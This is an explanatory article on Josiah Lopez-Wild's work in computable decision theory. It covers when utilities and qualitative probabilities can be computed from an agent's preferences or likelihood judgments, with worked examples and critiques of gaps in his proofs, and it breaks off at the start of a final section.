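# Josiah Lopez-Wild on decision theory and computable agents

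## Who is Josiah Lopez-Wild, and what problem does he work on?

Josiah Lopez-Wild is a philosopher who works on decision theory, probability theory and mathematical logic. In the standard account of decision theory, the study of rational choice, an agent has degrees of belief about what will happen, assigns a numerical value to each possible outcome, and picks the option with the highest average value. Mathematicians have proved that agents whose choices follow certain rules behave as if they had such numerical beliefs and values. Lopez-Wild asks whether an algorithm could find these numbers.

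According to Lopez-Wild's curriculum vitae, he studied at Northwestern University and the University of Wisconsin, Milwaukee, and was a doctoral student in the Department of Logic and Philosophy of Science at the University of California, Irvine, from 2020 to 2026. Simon Huttegger chaired the committee for his dissertation, *Foundations for Computable Bayesian Epistemology*. Bayesians hold that rational belief comes in degrees that obey the laws of probability. The dissertation responds to a long-standing worry among some Bayesians that this requires more calculation than anyone can do, and that it is odd to hold people to a standard nobody can meet.

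Two of his papers supply the program's foundations. "A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem" gives conditions under which an algorithm can recover an agent's values from its preferences. Lopez-Wild deposited the preprint in July 2024 and again in April 2026, and *Synthese* published the article in 2025 (volume 205). The paper won his department's Justine Lambert Prize for the best graduate paper on foundational issues in the sciences. Its companion, "Computable Qualitative Probability", does the same kind of work for belief, starting from judgments about which of two events is more likely. It has been on the PhilSci Archive, a preprint repository, since 2024, and his curriculum vitae lists it as under review. Lopez-Wild makes the general case for the program in "Computable Bayesian Epistemology" (*Philosophy of Science*, 2026), which places it within the debate between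 ideal and bounded theories of rationality.

His newest paper, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel 2026), shows that two of Hilary Putnam's goals conflict. Putnam wanted a system that assigns probabilities to the sentences of a language rich enough for science, and he wanted a machine to be able to use it. In a well-known framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1 and every arithmetical falsehood has probability 0. Defining those probabilities in the language of arithmetic would therefore also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. No algorithm can compute the probabilities either, because anything an algorithm can compute can be defined in arithmetic. Mercier and his co-authors then loosen the framework by tying probability to proof instead of truth. This makes some assignments definable,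 but they are still not computable.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), an earlier collaboration unrelated to computation, is about which acts are open to an agent, before any question of which act is best. A Cartesian frame is in effect a table, with a row for each act, a column for each state of the environment, and the resulting world in each cell. In one example, a driver values the seaside road at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway at 5 in any weather. Then she discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather. The driver with two roads is a "subagent" of the driver with three, because the driver with three would become her by committing never to take the country road. A member of a team is a subagent in a different way, because the rest of the team is part of her environment. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild prove that every case of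 subagency breaks down into these two kinds.

In the summer of 2022, Lopez-Wild was a research fellow at PIBBSS, a program that brings scholars from other disciplines into research on AI alignment, which aims to build AI systems that are safe and do what people want. The twelve-week program had 20 fellows, about five of them from philosophy. Reports that he has also written on language models and worked with the alignment researcher Abram Demski on trust are unconfirmed. Demski wrote *Understanding Trust* (2025) with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, not Lopez-Wild.

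### Gambles, preferences and expected utility

Decision theorists treat a risky option as a *gamble*, a probability distribution over possible outcomes. Suppose a concertgoer could get a front-row seat, a back seat, or no ticket. Waiting for a last-minute release might give her the front row with probability 1/2 and no ticket with probability 1/2. Buying a back seat now is also a gamble, with probability 1 on that outcome. Her *preference relation* is her ranking of all such gambles, possibly with ties.

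A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome to represent how much she values it. Suppose the front row has utility 10, the back seat 6 and no ticket 0. The *expected utility* of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Waiting has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, less than 6, so she buys the back seat. If the chance of a front-row seat rose to 0.7, the expected utility of waiting would be 7 and she would wait. At 0.6 she would be indifferent.

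An observer can see her choices but not her utilities, so he has to work backward from the choices. He can set the front row at 1 and no ticket at 0, since the choice of scale is free. He then looks for the probability at which she is indifferent between the back seat and a gamble that gives her either the front row or no ticket. She is indifferent when the chance of the front row is 0.6, so the back seat gets utility 0.6. Numbers found this way may not fit the rest of her choices, and they won't if her preferences are erratic enough.

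A *representation theorem* is a proof that an agent whose ranking of gambles obeys certain axioms can be described as ranking them by expected utility. The best known is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Its axioms require, roughly, that the agent can compare any two gambles, that her rankings never form a cycle, that mixing the same chance of a third gamble into two gambles does not change how she ranks them, and that no gamble is infinitely better or worse than another. If her ranking meets these conditions, there is a utility function such that she ranks one gamble at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as great. Conversely, anyone who ranks gambles by expected utility satisfies the axioms.

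### What such a theorem is for

How the theorem is used depends on what one takes decision theory to be. Lopez-Wild starts by distinguishing norms from descriptions.

Philosophers mostly read decision theory as an account of how a rational agent ought to choose. They then have to explain why she ought to maximize expected utility. David Lewis thought this needed little explanation, since on his view the theory only spells out platitudes about belief, desire and choice. Lara Buchak denies that rational agents must maximize expected utility, and has developed an alternative that allows a cautious agent to give extra weight to unlikely but very bad outcomes. Defenders of expected utility can appeal to a representation theorem, which shows that any agent who satisfies the axioms chooses as an expected-utility maximizer would. If rationality requires satisfying the axioms, then every rational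 agent chooses this way. Most people find it hard to deny that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The condition about mixing is more contentious, and Buchak's cautious agents violate it, so the theorem does not refute her, though it does narrow the disagreement to that one axiom.

In economics and psychology, the theory is usually a hypothesis about what people do. Milton Friedman and L. J. Savage held that individuals behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utility", and that this hypothesis should be judged by its predictions. The theorem makes the hypothesis testable, because a person acts as an expected-utility maximizer exactly when her choices obey all the axioms. An experimenter can't observe her utilities but can check whether her choices obey the axioms.

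Whether utilities are real is a separate question. Lopez-Wild calls people behaviorists if they think of a utility function as an observer's summary of an agent's choices. He is not referring to the psychological doctrine of the same name. James Joyce, for instance, writes that a decision maker need not have the concept of utility, as long as a third party who knew her ranking could represent it in the right way. On this view, the theorem gives the entire content of the claim that she maximizes expected utility.

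Mentalists think that utilities and probabilities are psychologically real and help to explain what people choose. Some of them doubt that an agent can find these quantities by introspection, and for them a representation theorem can ground a way of measuring them, much like the search for the concertgoer's 0.6. Others think she can introspect them, in which case she should calculate expected utilities before she chooses. She can then use the axioms to check the result, since preferences that run in a circle show that she has made a mistake. Mentalism is compatible with either a normative or a descriptive reading of the theory. Lewis combined it with the normative reading, while Bayesian cognitive scientists use it descriptively, modeling vision or the control of movement as approximate expected-utility maximization over quantities that the brain represents.

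The theorem guarantees that some utility function fits the agent's ranking. Mentalists also have to argue that this function is the one in her head, since she might have arrived at the same ranking in some other way.

### Computable, and merely listable

Several of these views require someone to calculate. An economist predicting a choice needs an actual utility function to put into the formula, and so does an agent who deliberates by doing the sum. Lopez-Wild's own work starts from this need to calculate.

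A function is *computable* if some algorithm returns the right output for every input, given unlimited but finite time and memory. Algorithms work on finite codes, and a gamble like the concertgoer's can be typed out as "front row, 1/2; no ticket, 1/2". But utilities and probabilities are real numbers, and most real numbers have endless decimal expansions that no machine could finish printing. Mercier and colleagues therefore follow the usual practice of asking for approximations. The algorithm receives a whole number *n* and must return a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the true value. For *n* = 10, the error is less than a thousandth. Both π and the square root of 2 are computable in this sense.

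*Computably enumerable* is a weaker notion that applies to sets. An algorithm can list the members of such a set, but it may never be able to confirm that something is not a member. The standard example is the set of computer programs that eventually halt. An algorithm can run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and list each one when it stops, so every program that halts eventually appears. But if a program has not appeared after a billion steps, it might halt later or run forever, and we cannot tell which from the list. Similarly, an agent might be able to keep listing gambles she strictly prefers to the back seat, and gambles she likes strictly less, without ever being able to certify a tie.

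The same example yields a number that nobody can compute. If the programs are in a numbered list, the number is the binary number between 0 and 1 whose *n*th digit is 1 if the *n*th program halts and 0 if it does not. It is well defined, since each program either halts or doesn't. But an algorithm that could approximate it to any desired precision would also determine which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

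The same worry applies to utilities, because the classical proof of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem depends on a number like the concertgoer's 0.6. She prefers the back seat if she has no chance of the front row, and prefers to wait if the front row is certain. By a continuity argument, she must be indifferent at exactly one probability in between. Lopez-Wild points out that this argument proves the number exists without constructing it.

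A working method for constructing the number has to be more careful than repeated halving, which can get stuck if the observer can confirm strict preferences but never ties. Suppose the number is 0.6. The observer offers her a chance of 1/2, and she takes the back seat, so the number is higher. He offers 3/4, and she waits, so it is lower. He then tries 5/8, and so on, closing in on 0.6. But if the number is 3/4, his second question ties, so he never gets an answer and can't tell that he has already found the number.

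None of this matters much when there are finitely many outcomes and gambles, because one can write down a suitable utility function explicitly. Philosophers often restrict themselves to such cases to keep their arguments clear, but economists generally don't. They define utility over every possible sum of money, or over gambles with a normal distribution (a bell curve). In those cases, the classical theorem guarantees that a utility function exists but gives no general method for finding it.

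### His two questions

Critics of expected utility theory have often complained that it is too hard for real agents. One response is to limit the agent's time or memory and ask how well she can do within that limit, which leads into computational complexity theory. Lopez-Wild instead requires only that the agent be limited to what is computable, because humans, other animals and algorithms in current use very probably all share that limit, whatever others they have. If a problem is uncomputable, then no realistic agent can solve it, even with faster hardware. A positive result is less useful in practice, because a computable function may still take longer to compute than anyone can wait. Lopez-Wild grants this, and says that a working economist would need an efficient algorithm.

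Within that setting, he asks when a theorist can represent an agent as maximizing a *computable* utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked the same question without requiring computability. His question is about whether the agent's values are the kind of thing an algorithm could hold.

He also asks whether a scientist with access to an agent's preferences can compute a utility function that represents them. The answers to the two questions can differ. For example, an agent might give outcome number *n* a utility of 1 if the *n*th program halts and 0 if it does not. Turing's result implies that no computable function represents her preferences. But a scientist who could question her could work out her utilities by asking how she ranks each outcome against one she values at 0 and one she values at 1. Lopez-Wild was surprised to find that a single theorem answers both questions.

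## Can an agent's utility function be computed from its preferences?

An algorithm can compute an agent's utilities from her preferences if she obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and another algorithm can list her strict preferences, in a sense Lopez-Wild defines. His assumptions exclude some familiar agents, including anyone who values every extra dollar equally.

### The axioms

Write P ≺ Q when the agent strictly prefers gamble Q to gamble P, P ~ Q when she is indifferent, and P ⪯ Q when one or the other holds. The mixture αP + (1 − α)R gives her P with probability α and R otherwise. In their usual form the axioms are:

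1. **Order.** For any gambles P and Q, either P ⪯ Q or Q ⪯ P. If P ⪯ Q and Q ⪯ R, then P ⪯ R.
2. **Independence.** If P ≺ Q, then αP + (1 − α)R ≺ αQ + (1 − α)R for every gamble R and every α above 0 and up to 1.
3. **Archimedean axiom.** If P ≺ Q ≺ R, then there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αP + (1 − α)R ≺ Q ≺ βP + (1 − β)R.

Lopez-Wild's preprint has ⪯ in place of ≺ in the second and third axioms, which makes the third too strong. Suppose P and Q have utility 0 and R has utility 1. Then P ⪯ Q ⪯ R, so the printed axiom requires some mixture of P and R to be no better than Q. But every mixture with some weight on R has an expected utility above 0. Expected utility maximizers therefore violate the printed axiom, unless they are indifferent among all gambles.

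The second axiom is too weak as printed. A concertgoer might regard every chance of a front-row seat as equally good, however small, and mind only having no chance at all. Mixing two options with a third never reverses her ranking of them, and the strict Archimedean axiom never applies to her because she has only two levels of preference. Yet she does not maximize expected utility. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (Hosoya 2023) states the axiom as strict independence, which rules her out because she prefers a front-row seat to no ticket but is indifferent once each is mixed equally with a front-row seat.

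Neither slip damages the main theorems, because the theorems also assume that preferences are continuous. If P ≺ Q ≺ R, a mixture of P and R with nearly all its weight on P is very close to P, so by continuity it also ranks below Q. This gives the strict form of the Archimedean axiom. With continuity, the weak form of independence is also enough, by a version of the theorem that Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved in 1953.

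### Where the classical proof stops

The classical proof picks two gambles with R ≺ S and assigns them the values 0 and 1. If P lies between them, its value is the unique number t for which P ~ (1 − t)R + tS. If P is worse than R, its value is −t/(1 − t), where t is the number for which R ~ (1 − t)P + tS. For example, if the agent is indifferent between R and an even chance of P or S, then P has the value −1. If P is better than S, its value is 1/t, where t is the number for which S ~ (1 − t)R + tP.

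Once t is known, the rest is arithmetic. But the proof shows only that t exists, so an algorithm has to search for it by consulting the agent's preferences, which must be in a form the algorithm can use.

### Preferences that an algorithm can list

Lopez-Wild assumes that the outcomes form a *computable Polish space*. In such a space, any two outcomes have a distance between them, and a countable list of reference outcomes contains some that are arbitrarily close to any given outcome. An algorithm can compute the distance between any two reference outcomes, and the space has no gaps where a limit should be. The real numbers are one example, with the fractions as reference points. Another is the set of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, where two sequences are close if they agree for a long time before they differ.

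The gambles over such a space also form a computable Polish space. Its reference points are the simple gambles, which have finitely many reference outcomes and rational probabilities. Two gambles are within ε of each other if one can turn the first into the second by moving at most ε of the probability any distance and the rest no farther than ε. For example, a sure $10 is within 0.01 of a gamble that pays $10.01 with probability 0.99 and a million dollars with probability 0.01.

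A preference relation is continuous if small enough changes to a gamble never overturn a strict preference. It is *computable continuous* if, in addition, a program can take any simple gamble D and list balls that together cover exactly the gambles strictly preferred to D, and do the same for the gambles strictly worse than D. Each ball is specified by a simple gamble and a rational radius. The program lists balls because there are usually too many gambles to list one at a time. If the agent strictly prefers one simple gamble to another, the program will confirm this in finite time, but it never confirms indifference.

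### What Lopez-Wild proves

By Theorem 1, if a preference relation over gambles is computable continuous and satisfies the axioms, there is a computable function v that assigns each gamble a number, with P ⪯ Q exactly when v(P) ≤ v(Q). The value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts. By Theorem 2, if u(x) is the value of getting outcome x for certain, then u is a computable utility function, and the agent ranks gambles by their expected utility under u.

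The proof relies on the fact that a real number can be computed if, for any fraction q, one can confirm that the number is below q whenever it is, and above q whenever it is. For q between 0 and 1, the mixture (1 − q)R + qS is worth exactly q, so P is worth less than q exactly when P ≺ (1 − q)R + qS, and this preference will eventually appear on the agent's list. Other fractions need a different comparison. To confirm that P is worth more than 2, one checks that an even chance of P or R is better than S. To confirm that P is worth less than −1, one checks that an even chance of P or S is worse than R.

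The preprint has a small gap here. Lopez-Wild treats fractions above or below all the agent's utilities as a separate case, but in general no algorithm can decide which fractions those are. He also makes the mixture comparisons only for simple gambles. Making them for all gambles closes the gap, because the comparisons work for any fraction, whether or not some gamble has that utility.

An outside observer can use the same procedure, even if no algorithm can produce the agent's preferences. He treats her as an *oracle*, a source of answers that an algorithm can consult. He needs reports of her strict preferences, and one pair of gambles that she ranks strictly to fix the utility scale. He can find such a pair by searching, unless she is indifferent among all gambles.

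In the classical theorem, any two utility functions for the same agent differ only in their zero point and unit, so the second equals *a* times the first plus *b*, with *a* positive. Corollary 1 adds that *a* and *b* are computable. As stated, this is false. The earlier uncomputable number, whose digits record which programs halt, is positive, so using it as *a* leaves the agent's ranking unchanged. The proof, however, assumes that the second function, u\*, is computable too. In that case, an algorithm can compute *a* = (u\*(S) − u\*(R)) / (u(S) − u(R)) from four computable numbers, and then *b* = u\*(R) − *a*u(R).

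### A worked example

The concertgoer from the first section values no ticket at 0, a back seat at 0.6 and the front row at 1. Suppose a friend offers to toss a coin for his back seat. She gets the seat with probability 1/2 and no ticket otherwise, so the offer is worth 0.3 to her. An observer wants to find this value but knows only that it is between 0 and 1. He can only wait for her strict preferences to show up.

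He runs two searches in parallel. One looks for confirmation that she likes the coin toss more than a 1/3 chance of the front row (and otherwise no ticket). The other looks for confirmation that she likes it less than a 2/3 chance. Every number is above 1/3 or below 2/3, so at least one search must halt, and he acts on whichever halts first. If it is the first search, he discards the bottom third of the interval; if it is the second, he discards the top third. Then he divides what is left into thirds and starts again.

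| Round | Interval at the start | Chances he tests | What he confirms | Interval left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.333 and 0.667 | less than 0.667 | 0 to 0.667 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.667 | 0.222 and 0.444 | more than 0.222 (finishes first) | 0.222 to 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.222 to 0.667 | 0.370 and 0.519 | less than 0.519 | 0.222 to 0.519 |
| 4 | 0.222 to 0.519 | 0.321 and 0.420 | less than 0.420 | 0.222 to 0.420 |

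Each round shrinks the interval to two thirds of its width. After 12 rounds the interval is (2/3)¹², or about 0.0077, wide, so its midpoint is within 0.004 of the true value. Each further decimal place takes about six more rounds, though there is no limit on how long a round might last.

A tie does not stop the procedure. If the coin toss were worth exactly 1/3, the first search in round 1 would run forever, but the second would still halt. The observer never learns that the value is exactly 0.3, but he can confine it to smaller and smaller intervals, which is all that computing a real number requires.

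### What continuity excludes

A gamble that pays n dollars with probability 1/n and otherwise nothing has an expected payout of one dollar, whatever n is. As n grows, the gamble approaches a sure payment of nothing, because the probability of winning shrinks toward zero. Someone who values money linearly prefers all of these gambles to a sure 50 cents, and prefers 50 cents to nothing. But if her preferences were continuous, she would prefer 50 cents to any gamble close enough to a sure nothing. Her preferences are therefore not continuous, so Lopez-Wild's theorems do not apply to her.

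Diminishing returns do not help if utility still grows without limit. If her utility is the square root of the money she has, a prize of n² dollars with probability 1/n causes the same problem. Hosoya gives the general argument. If utility has no upper limit, one can choose outcomes whose utilities grow faster than 2ⁿ and give the nth a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. These gambles approach a sure outcome, but their expected utilities do not approach the utility of that outcome. Preferences that satisfy independence are therefore continuous if and only if they have a continuous utility function that is bounded, meaning that it stays between two fixed numbers. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, traces the link between continuity and boundedness to earlier work by Lucien Foldes, Jean-Michel Grandmont and David Kreps.

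The restriction to bounded utilities is serious for economics, where square-root and logarithmic utilities are standard. Lopez-Wild mentions boundedness only inside a proof, while his conclusion presents the result as covering agents with preferences over all probability distributions on the real numbers. It does cover these agents if their utilities are bounded, but economists often combine the normally distributed gambles he wants to include with the exponential utility function −e⁻ˣ, which has no lower bound on the real line.

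Some of the restriction is unavoidable for an agent who ranks every possible gamble. If she values money linearly, a gamble that pays 2ᵏ dollars with probability 2⁻ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, has infinite expected utility. But continuity also excludes an agent who values money linearly and ranks only simple gambles, because each gamble in the n-dollar sequence has just two outcomes.

One remedy is to allow only gambles that meet integrability conditions, which keep expected utilities finite. *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* (2012) notes that this makes unbounded utilities possible again. Hosoya instead weakens continuity, requiring it only within each of a growing series of outcome sets, such as the sums of money between −n and n. Together with independence, this weaker condition is equivalent to having a continuous utility function, bounded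 or not.

Hosoya's remedy should work for computability too. Lopez-Wild's theorems give a computable utility function for each range of sums. If these functions all assign 0 and 1 to the same two outcomes, they agree wherever their ranges overlap. If one program can list the agent's preferences for every range, an algorithm can find the utility of a sum by choosing a range that contains it and using that range's function. The result would cover only gambles with a largest possible gain and loss, so it would leave out normal distributions.

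Continuity also limits how an agent may value outcomes that are certain. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski asks whether any preferences worth representing cannot be represented by a computable utility function. Suppose the outcomes are infinite histories, and an agent assigns 1 to a history if somebody ever presses a button and 0 if nobody does. A history in which the first press comes on day one million is very close to one with no press, but their utilities differ by 1. No program can compute this function, because at some point it would have to rule out any later press. Demski also suggests, without much enthusiasm, that a utility function should be computable because an agent has to be able to use it in her calculations.

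### From utilities back to preferences

The classical theorem also has a converse, which goes from utilities to preferences, but Lopez-Wild proves only part of a computable version of it. In Theorem 3, he shows that if the utility function is computable and the outcome space is *computably compact*, then the resulting preferences are computable continuous and satisfy the other axioms. A space is computably compact if, whenever an algorithm lists open sets that together cover it, another algorithm can find finitely many sets from the start of the list that already cover it. The interval from 0 to 1 is computably compact, unlike the whole real line. He leaves open whether the theorem needs compactness.

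The utility function only has to be bounded. The proof uses compactness in just one step, to get a computable bound on the utilities. It then applies a result from Hoyrup and Rojas's *Computability of probability measures and Martin-Löf randomness over metric spaces* (2007). If a computable function has a computable bound, an algorithm can compute its expected value under any gamble. This result holds on every computable Polish space, compact or not. Any bounded utility function stays between −M and M for some whole number M, which is computable, so compactness isn't needed to supply the bound.

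Hoyrup and Rojas show how to approximate the expected value of a non-negative computable function from below, by adding up the contributions found so far. Without a bound on the function, this gives no upper limit, because an outcome with a tiny probability that the algorithm has not yet examined might have an enormous value. If a function f stays between −M and M, however, both M + f and M − f are non-negative. Approximating the expected value of M + f from below gives a lower limit for the expected value of f, and doing the same for M − f gives an upper limit. *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space* proves the same result for bounded computable functions by squeezing the function between simpler ones.

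An algorithm that can compute expected utilities can also list preferences. It computes the expected utility of a simple gamble D, then enumerates the gambles with lower expected utility and those with higher. Together with the earlier result that continuity requires boundedness, this proves the converse. An agent's preferences are computable continuous and satisfy independence exactly when she maximizes the expected value of a bounded, computable utility function. Compactness is therefore unnecessary if the utility function is required to be bounded, and the agent who values money linearly shows why that requirement is needed. The argument has its own nonconstructive step, because someone who has a program for the utility function may have no way to find M. He may therefore know that a program for listing the preferences exists without knowing which one it is.

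### Other work on computing utilities

Economists took up the subject earlier. In *Computable preference and utility*, Richter and Wong (2000) study how utilities represent preferences, using recursive analysis, an older name for the theory of computation with real numbers. They cite a recursive counterexample to Gérard Debreu's theorem that continuous preferences over, for example, bundles of goods have a continuous utility function. Debreu's theorem does not involve gambles, so an observer in that setting cannot use Lopez-Wild's method of measuring one option against mixtures of two others. Lopez-Wild's preprint does not cite Richter and Wong, but he says only that he knows of no systematic discussion of computability in decision theory in the philosophical literature.

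Others have used proof assistants to check the classical theorem, which is a different task from computing utilities. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) formalize it in Isabelle in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, and Li (2025) does so in Lean 4 in *From Axioms to Algorithms*. Li says the work yields explicit computational procedures, but it covers only finite sets of outcomes, where the utilities are easy to write down. The probabilities can be any real numbers, and the code relies on a test for whether two gambles are equal, which Li marks as noncomputable.

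Li's version also has a problem with strict and weak preference. Under its continuity axiom, if p is at least as good as q, q is at least as good as r, and p is strictly better than r, then some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q. But q can be p itself, and then some mixture of p and r must be strictly better than p. Independence implies that every such mixture is strictly worse than p. The axioms therefore hold only for an agent who is indifferent among all gambles, and any constant utility function represents her.

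## Can degrees of belief be computed from judgments of which event is likelier?

Few people can say whether their confidence in rain tomorrow is 60% or 63%, but most can say whether they think rain is likelier than drawing a spade from a full deck. Bernard Koopman and I. J. Good took such comparisons to be more basic than numerical probabilities. In their view, the numbers are a scale for measuring belief, as meters are for distance. In *Computable Qualitative Probability*, Lopez-Wild asks when an algorithm can find the numbers. His answer, which parallels his theorem about utility, is that an algorithm can find them if another algorithm can list the agent's strict comparisons. This result is correct, but his proof needs repairs.

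### The axioms

A *qualitative probability* is a ranking of events by likelihood. Write A ⪯ B when the agent thinks B is at least as likely as A, A ≺ B when she thinks B is strictly likelier, and A ~ B when she thinks they are equally likely. The ranking covers a *σ-algebra*, a collection of events that contains the complement of every member and the union of every sequence of members. It has to satisfy two axioms:

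1. **Order.** The agent can compare any two events, and her comparisons are transitive. The impossible event ∅ is at the bottom of the ranking and the certain event Ω is at the top, strictly above ∅.
2. **Additivity.** Suppose B₁ and B₂ cannot both happen. If A₁ ⪯ B₁ and A₂ ⪯ B₂, then A₁ ∪ A₂ ⪯ B₁ ∪ B₂. If either of the first two comparisons is strict, so is the last.

For example, someone who thinks the gray horse is likelier to win a race than the black one must also think "gray or brown" is likelier than "black or brown". A probability measure P is *compatible* with the ranking if P(A) ≤ P(B) exactly when A ⪯ B.

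These axioms do not guarantee that a compatible probability measure exists. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a ranking of events, built from five outcomes, that satisfies the axioms but fits no probability measure. Even when a compatible measure exists, it may not be unique. If an agent considers only one toss of a bent coin, and judges heads likelier than tails but tails still possible, any probability of heads between 1/2 and 1 fits.

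*Atomlessness* solves both problems when combined with a continuity condition. An atom is an event with positive probability that one cannot split into two less likely parts, such as "heads" for the agent with one toss. In an atomless ranking, every event above ∅ contains another ranked strictly between it and ∅. (Lopez-Wild's printed definition omits the requirement that the smaller event be strictly less likely. An atom with a probability-zero part would then pass the test, because removing that part leaves a smaller event that is equally likely.) Atomlessness is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness. *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms* (Mackenzie 2016) allows an atom if there are three non-overlapping events, each at least as likely as the atom and each made up of atoms less likely than the original one.

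The continuity condition, *monotone continuity*, comes from Villegas (1964). It requires that if no event in a growing sequence is likelier than B, then the union of the sequence is not likelier than B either. For example, an agent who thinks B is at least as likely as "a head comes up within n tosses", for every n, must also think B is at least as likely as "a head comes up eventually". The condition makes the resulting measure countably additive, which means that the probability of the union of an infinite sequence of non-overlapping events is the sum of their probabilities.

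De Finetti rejected countable additivity because it rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. If every ticket has the same positive probability, the total is infinite, and if every ticket has probability zero, the total is zero. Lopez-Wild gives an independent reason for accepting countable additivity in "Computable Bayesian Epistemology", where he argues that no computable measure is merely finitely additive, so a computable agent cannot believe in de Finetti's lottery. But that result is about algorithms that must find an event's probability from a code for the event, however complicated the event is. His theorem about rankings involves only computing the probabilities of simple events, which is easy for the lottery, since every finite set of tickets has probability 0 and every set that leaves out only finitely many has probability 1. Under countable additivity, the probabilities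 of simple events determine all the others, whereas in the lottery they leave open the probability of drawing an even-numbered ticket.

### Villegas's proof

Villegas first shows that in an atomless ranking, every event divides into two equally likely halves. Splitting Ω in half, then splitting each half, and so on, gives 2ⁿ equally likely pieces after n rounds. Each possible outcome belongs to one piece at every round, so an infinite string of 0s and 1s can record which half it fell into each time. Reading this string as a binary fraction gives a number X between 0 and 1.

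X works like a fair spinner. The event that X is at most 1/4 has probability 1/4, and likewise for any other number between 0 and 1. For each event A there is exactly one number *a* such that A is as likely as "X is at most *a*". Villegas defines P(A) as that *a* and proves P is the only compatible measure.

An algorithm cannot follow these steps, just as it cannot follow those of the classical utility proof. Villegas shows that the halves exist but not how to find them, and the number *a* comes from a continuity argument.

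### What Lopez-Wild adds

Lopez-Wild assumes that a countable list of *simple events* generates the σ-algebra. Given the positions of two simple events on the list, an algorithm can find the positions of their union, their intersection and their complements. For an infinite series of coin tosses, the simple events are those that depend on only finitely many tosses.

His new assumption is that strict comparisons between simple events are computably enumerable. For any simple event R, one program can list the simple events that the agent thinks are less likely than R, and another can list those she thinks are likelier, but neither has to confirm that an event is equally likely.

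The main theorem is that if such a ranking is atomless and monotonely continuous, then it has exactly one compatible probability measure, and that measure is computable. A measure is computable here if one program can approximate the probability of any simple event to any requested precision. The theorem therefore gives theorists conditions under which an agent's beliefs are computable. One can also compute the measure from the ranking, so an observer who has access only to the agent's comparisons can work out her probabilities.

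### His proof

Lopez-Wild turns Villegas's halving into an algorithm. The halves are usually not simple events, so he introduces *almost-computable* events. An event is almost-computable if an algorithm can list simple events whose union is that event, and another can do the same for its complement.

With both lists, one can confirm any strict comparison between an almost-computable event U and a simple event R. If U is likelier than R, then by monotone continuity finitely many of the events on U's list are together likelier than R, and a search will find them. If U is less likely than R, then the complement of U is likelier than the complement of R, and the same search works on the complement's list.

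To halve an event, the algorithm keeps two growing parts, B and C, and a remainder D. Neither part is ever likelier than the other combined with the remainder. At each step, the algorithm moves a little of D into one part, moves about half of what is left into the other, and keeps the rest as the new remainder. The remainder loses at least half its probability each time, so in the limit it has probability zero, and B and C are equally likely.

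Repeated halving yields the fair spinner X. To find the probability of a simple event R, the algorithm compares R with "X is less than q" for many fractions q. It eventually detects every strict comparison, so it can narrow P(R) down to an interval as small as one likes. The midpoint of that interval is a good estimate, although the paper prints half the interval's width instead.

### Repairs

According to Lemma 3 in the paper, a computable union of almost-computable events is almost-computable. This is true for finite unions but false for infinite ones. For example, in the space of infinite binary sequences, the union of the events "n zeros, then a one" for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on contains every sequence except the one that is all zeros. Its complement, the set containing only that sequence, is not a union of simple events, because every nonempty simple event contains infinitely many sequences.

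Ignoring events of probability zero does not save the lemma either. Suppose the coin is fair, and take the event "the first 1 comes at toss n" only for those n where the nth computer program halts. An algorithm can list these events. The probability of their union is the uncomputable number from earlier, whose binary digits record which programs halt. Almost-computable events always have computable probabilities, so the union is not almost computable.

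The main theorem does not need the lemma in this generality. Lopez-Wild uses infinite unions to handle "X is less than q" for every fraction q, including ones like 1/3 whose binary expansion never ends. But fractions whose denominators are powers of 2 are enough to approximate any probability, and for these the event is a finite union. For q = 3/8, it consists of three of the eight pieces from the third round of halving.

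The halving step has a worse problem, because some spaces have no almost-computable half. One example is the space of sequences of tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3. This space is compact, so if the two lists for an almost-computable event together cover it, finitely many entries already do, and the event must be simple. But an event that depends on n tosses of this coin has probability k/3ⁿ for some whole number k, and this is never 1/2 because 3ⁿ is odd. The spinner theorem fails even for a fair coin, since no simple event has probability 1/3. Lopez-Wild points out in a footnote to *Testing for Priors* that sets with this sort of two-sided listing are both open and closed, and that many spaces have no interesting sets of this kind.

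The remainder D causes the trouble because it may still contain outcomes after its probability has shrunk to zero. Gács, Hoyrup and Rojas (2009) allow for this in *Randomness on Computable Probability Spaces*, where they call a set *almost decidable* if, roughly, an algorithm can decide membership except on a set of probability zero. Both halves are then almost decidable, and so are finite unions of such sets. *Effective recurrence for computable measure-preserving transformations* (2026) uses the same notion and shows that almost decidable sets have computable probabilities. Unlike Lopez-Wild, who has to find a measure, Gács, Hoyrup and Rojas start with one, and they also prove a numerical counterpart of the spinner theorem: every atomless computable probability space is equivalent, up to probability zero, to the interval from 0 to 1 with its usual length.

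Lopez-Wild also claims to detect ties in his proof. He runs finitely many comparisons, waits until all but one have settled, and concludes that the last is a tie, but it might just be slow to settle. He could fix this by searching for a division in which all the required comparisons are strict, which atomlessness guarantees to exist.

### A more direct method

The probabilities can be computed without using exact halves. This method is not Lopez-Wild's, but it starts from the same assumptions and shows that his main theorem is true.

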